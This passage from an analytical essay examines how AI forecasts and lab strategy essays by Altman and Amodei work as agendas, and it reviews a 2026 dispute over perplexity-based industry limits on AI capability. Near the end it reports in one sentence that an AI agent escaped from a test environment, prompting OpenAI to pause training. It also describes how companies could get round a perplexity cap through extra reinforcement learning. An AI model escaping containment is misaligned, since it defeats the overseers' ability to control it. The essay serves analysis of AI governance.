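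Nor does an expectation's influence show that it is true. The Organizations and Markets post contains the argument that theories affect reality only as far as they really explain it. But according to *The modes of performativity* (Unal, Polillo and colleagues, 2025), a representation needs credibility, authority, legitimate proponents and a receptive audience to take effect. Truth may help with all of these, but it isn't on the list, and the Strategic Computing Initiative got its billion dollars on the basis of expectations that weren't true.

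Critics who think AGI is far off therefore need evidence about the technology itself. Belsunces Gonçalves largely assumes the answer, since he calls AGI a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible". The AI Now Institute does offer evidence, citing a 2025 survey of nearly five hundred AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. It also cites scholars who hold that large models cannot create anything, only remix what people have already made. The second claim now looks weak. In October 2026, as OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about how sharply waves can focus that had been open since 1991, so there was no existing proof to remix. The result removes one reason for thinking that the forecasts must be empty,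 though it does not show when AGI will arrive.

The critics have a better argument, which is that the public can hear a biased sample of forecasts even when no forecaster is biased. If a hundred honest forecasters publish a hundred different dates, companies raising money will quote the early ones, and journalists will prefer the dramatic ones. Marcus complains of something like this when he says that the podcasts that promoted AI 2027 would not let him reply. The argument gives outsiders a reason to discount a famous timeline somewhat, but not to dismiss it, and it doesn't apply to someone who has examined the forecasters' evidence directly.

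In another reply, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, as the critics' opponents do, but they argue that changes in people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results can be verified and on open-ended ones. For example, a computer can check the proof of the local smoothing conjecture line by line, but no such check exists for a plan to reorganise a hospital.

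If they are right, a timeline needs two dates, one for when AI can do something and one for when it changes how people live. Lifland and colleagues could be right about the first while the second is decades away. Expectations probably affect the second date more, because people set laws, budgets and working habits partly according to what they think is coming. Mathematicians' expectations could affect how many people worked on the local smoothing conjecture, but not whether it was true.

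## AI laboratories' strategy documents as agendas

AI 2027 depends on its readers to act on it. The head of an AI company who publishes an expectation can also spend the company's money on fulfilling it. Such a document therefore has a better chance of becoming an agenda, but its influence is harder to study, because the executive may be announcing what he would have done anyway.

### Two essays from the autumn of 2024

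Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, published "The Intelligence Age" on 23 September 2024. Dario Amodei, who runs its rival Anthropic, followed in October with "Machines of Loving Grace". *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares the two essays and treats them as attempts to establish a "sociotechnical imaginary", Jasanoff and Kim's term for a shared vision of a desirable future that institutions perform in public until it seems natural. It cites van Lente only in passing. An imaginary differs from an expectation in van Lente's sense because it is a future that its holders want, whereas people can also organise their work around an expectation they dread.

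Barkett uses critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how a text's wording and omissions construct a social situation. He chose two essays of the same genre, published weeks apart by competitors with different reputations, so that whatever the essays share is less likely to come from one man's personality.

He finds four shared operations. In "self-exemption", the author rejects the role of prophet and then makes prophecies. Amodei complains of AI leaders who talk like prophets leading people to salvation, then forecasts the defeat of most diseases and a doubled human lifespan. "Teleological naturalization" makes AGI look like the next stage of history instead of the result of decisions and investments, as when Altman moves from the Stone Age to the Intelligence Age in two sentences. In "qualified acknowledgment", the author concedes a risk but makes it part of the optimistic story.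 Altman grants that AI will disrupt labour markets, then remarks that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter. "Implicit indispensability" means describing a future that people cannot reach without companies like the author's, while saying little about the company's commercial interest.

The essays differ mainly in style. Altman makes declarations in about a thousand words, while Amodei hedges and gives estimates in about ten thousand. Barkett calls Altman a prophet and Amodei a scientist. He argues that because two rivals with reasons to sound different made the same moves, those moves must come partly from the position their companies share.

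Two essays are little evidence for this claim, and Barkett admits that no other company is in quite the same position. Comparing them with essays by AI enthusiasts who have no company would help more. If a retired professor made the same four moves in a hopeful essay about AI, the companies' position could not explain them.

Barkett is also too hard on Amodei. He counts a hedge as real if it narrows the claims that follow, and some of Amodei's do. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei is very sceptical that a century of biological progress could fit into one year, because experiments take time, and he sees no strong reason to think that AI will favour democracy. Barkett writes that neither essay mentions commercial dynamics, but near the beginning of *Machines of Loving Grace* Amodei attributes the development of AI to "powerful market forces".

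### Who gets which task

Altman's script is mostly about building. He writes that chips and energy must become abundant, or AI will be a scarce resource that people fight wars over and that mainly the rich can use. Siegler, in *An AI Call to Arms*, reads this as an appeal to governments, which were about to meet at the United Nations. Workers have the task of adapting. In *Three Observations*, a post from February 2025, Altman divided the work more openly between OpenAI, which would build AGI, and the public, which would work out how to live with it. He thought the technical road looked "fairly clear", but that public policy and collective opinion mattered a lot in deciding how to integrate AGI into society.

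Amodei assigns more roles. He wants democratic governments to form a coalition that secures the supply chain for AI, builds quickly and keeps chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would share the benefits with countries that support it, and its adversaries would eventually give up competing. AI companies are to cooperate closely with the democratic governments and, together with policymakers in rich countries, make sure that poor countries are not left out. Citizens are to fight for democracy. The regulators he discusses are mostly the agencies that approve drugs, which he considers too slow.

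Like the participants in van Merkerk's workshops, Amodei assigns roles to absent people. Barkett complains that both essays present people in poor countries as beneficiaries, though they did not help write them. The adversaries also have no reason to accept their role, and unlike most absent parties, they can finance their own script.

Later events that fit a script are not always its effects. The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, two years before Amodei recommended such a policy. He may have strengthened the case for it, but he was also describing existing US policy.

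### AI companies in the promise-requirement cycle

This section applies van Lente's cycle to AI companies and does not report a published finding. The opportunity was that models kept improving as companies trained them with more computing power. The promise is called AGI, an unusual umbrella term. While "membrane technology" covered several techniques, "AGI" mostly groups many uses, from curing diseases to tutoring children, around broadly one technique. This makes the field riskier than a collection of independent projects, because most of the promises fail together if the technique stalls, and many could come true at once if it works.

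Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI" to AGI, which he finds imprecise and full of hype. But his essay still uses the new term as an umbrella, promising that powerful AI will bring progress in health, neuroscience, economic development, governance and work.

Financial markets offer the clearest sign that investors have accepted a promise. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026) that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds that year. But the lenders may have accepted a narrower promise than AGI, because a cloud company with other profitable businesses could repay them even if AGI never arrived. The borrowing shows confidence in these companies and in the demand for computing. Shares in a company that does little besides AI would better measure belief in AGI.

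Altman turned the promise into a specification in September 2025, in a post that the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World quotes in *Sam Altman* (2025). He suggested that with ten gigawatts of computing, AI might work out how to cure cancer, and he therefore wanted a factory that could produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week. Power companies, chip makers and builders can divide up this work, and anyone can count the gigawatts. But the specification covers only infrastructure, so OpenAI could meet it and have its ten gigawatts after ten weeks without finding a cure for cancer.

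In October 2025 Altman announced two goals for automating OpenAI's own research: an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. The first date has passed, but the job title "intern" doesn't specify which tasks the system must do, how well, or with how much help, so people could look at the same system and disagree about whether OpenAI had met its goal.

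Even assessors with good access struggle with questions of this kind. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

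A new promise can make assessment even harder. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, writes that the goal is "more useful intelligence within reach", not simply more computing or bigger models. She wants to judge progress partly by how much useful work AI makes possible. This is closer to what customers care about than gigawatts are, but until OpenAI says how it will measure useful work, it will be much harder to show that the company has fallen short.

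### A dispute over limits

An agenda can also form around holding a technology back. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed industry-wide limits on AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. He suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as the measure.

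A language model gives a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N words that actually followed, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity.

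The companies' moves over the next two weeks illustrate mutual positioning. Pachocki's post linked to an essay by Amodei on the need to pace AI development. He also published OpenAI's perplexity figures, conceding that they would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Daniel Kokotajlo of AI 2027 thanked OpenAI and added that this was more than Anthropic had done. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's figures too.

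Companies rarely share such data, so before OpenAI published its own, Anthropic had no need to explain why it had not. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that he is "responding in kind", which is direct evidence that OpenAI's document changed what Anthropic disclosed. That is a much smaller matter than a change in how Anthropic trains its models.

Kaplan accepts the aim but objects to basing the limit on perplexity. Perplexity describes a model after its first stage of training, when it has only learned to predict text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, companies reward the model for doing tasks such as writing code or solving scientific problems. Kaplan argues that perplexity therefore misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit based on it would push them towards more reinforcement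 learning. A company that had reached the limit could spend its computing power on the second stage, making its models more capable without changing their measured perplexity.

The obvious alternative, a limit on computing power, has a different weakness. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes prefers perplexity because much recent progress comes from using computing power more efficiently. If a company halves the computing power needed to train a model, it can train a better one under a computing cap but not under a perplexity cap. As with ceramic and polymer membranes, comparing the two options exposes the weakness of each, and anyone who joins the discussion now has to take a position on which measure to use.

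Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made the proposal company policy on 30 November. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they give human empowerment and control as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable it becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and companies would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. But they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

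Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He is right for now, because a limit without a number cannot stop anyone. In the terms of the cycle, some companies have accepted a promise of restraint, but nobody has yet turned it into a requirement.

Amodei's announcements that same day were more specific. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic was delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Both are limits on time rather than ability, so an insider could easily check them. But they bind only Anthropic, whereas OpenAI's limits would bind everyone if the companies ever agreed on them, and the 14-day wait may be too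 short to matter.

### Other explanations for the same conduct

None of this shows that the documents steer the companies. Barkett says his method shows how the essays work as texts, not how anyone received them. Siegler thought the appeal for infrastructure was the real substance of Altman's essay, but expected the remark about superintelligence to get all the attention. The next day, Fortune used that remark as the headline of a report by Morris (2024), *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days' away*. One headline is weak evidence, but readers who notice only the predicted date are unlikely to take up the tasks the essay sets out for them.

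The funding may also come before the essay. Siegler wonders whether Altman wrote the essay to help close a funding round of more than $6 billion. If the investors had already made up their minds, the essay was a by-product of the funding.

Technical results may also explain why the companies spent more. In Altman's own short history of the field, deep learning worked, improved predictably with scale, and so received more resources. But expectations still play a part. A company orders a data centre years in advance because it expects the trend to continue, much as chip makers relied on Moore's law. It is harder to tell whether publishing an expectation has any effect beyond that of holding it in private.

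Competition and accidents matter as well. OpenAI paused its most advanced training in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a test environment, and that escape explains the pause better than any essay does. OpenAI says that the pause hurt its competitive position and that cautious companies need shared rules to avoid falling behind. A company in that position would want its rivals to slow down regardless of what anyone had promised about the future.

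Dated records of how companies use their computing power could help to separate these explanations. If a company was announcing a decision it had already made, its use of computing would change before publication. If it was reacting to competitors or to its own experiments, the changes would follow the competitors' product launches or the company's test results. If the document itself had an effect, readers who had not planned to act should move in the direction of the script after publication. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* is a first step, covering how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates computing. Anthropic expects these numbers to shift if companies coordinate on pacing.

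A limit on perplexity would provide a sharper test. Suppose several companies adopted one, and those close to the limit moved computing power into reinforcement learning while those far below it did not. Competition and technical progress affect both groups, so they could not easily explain the difference.
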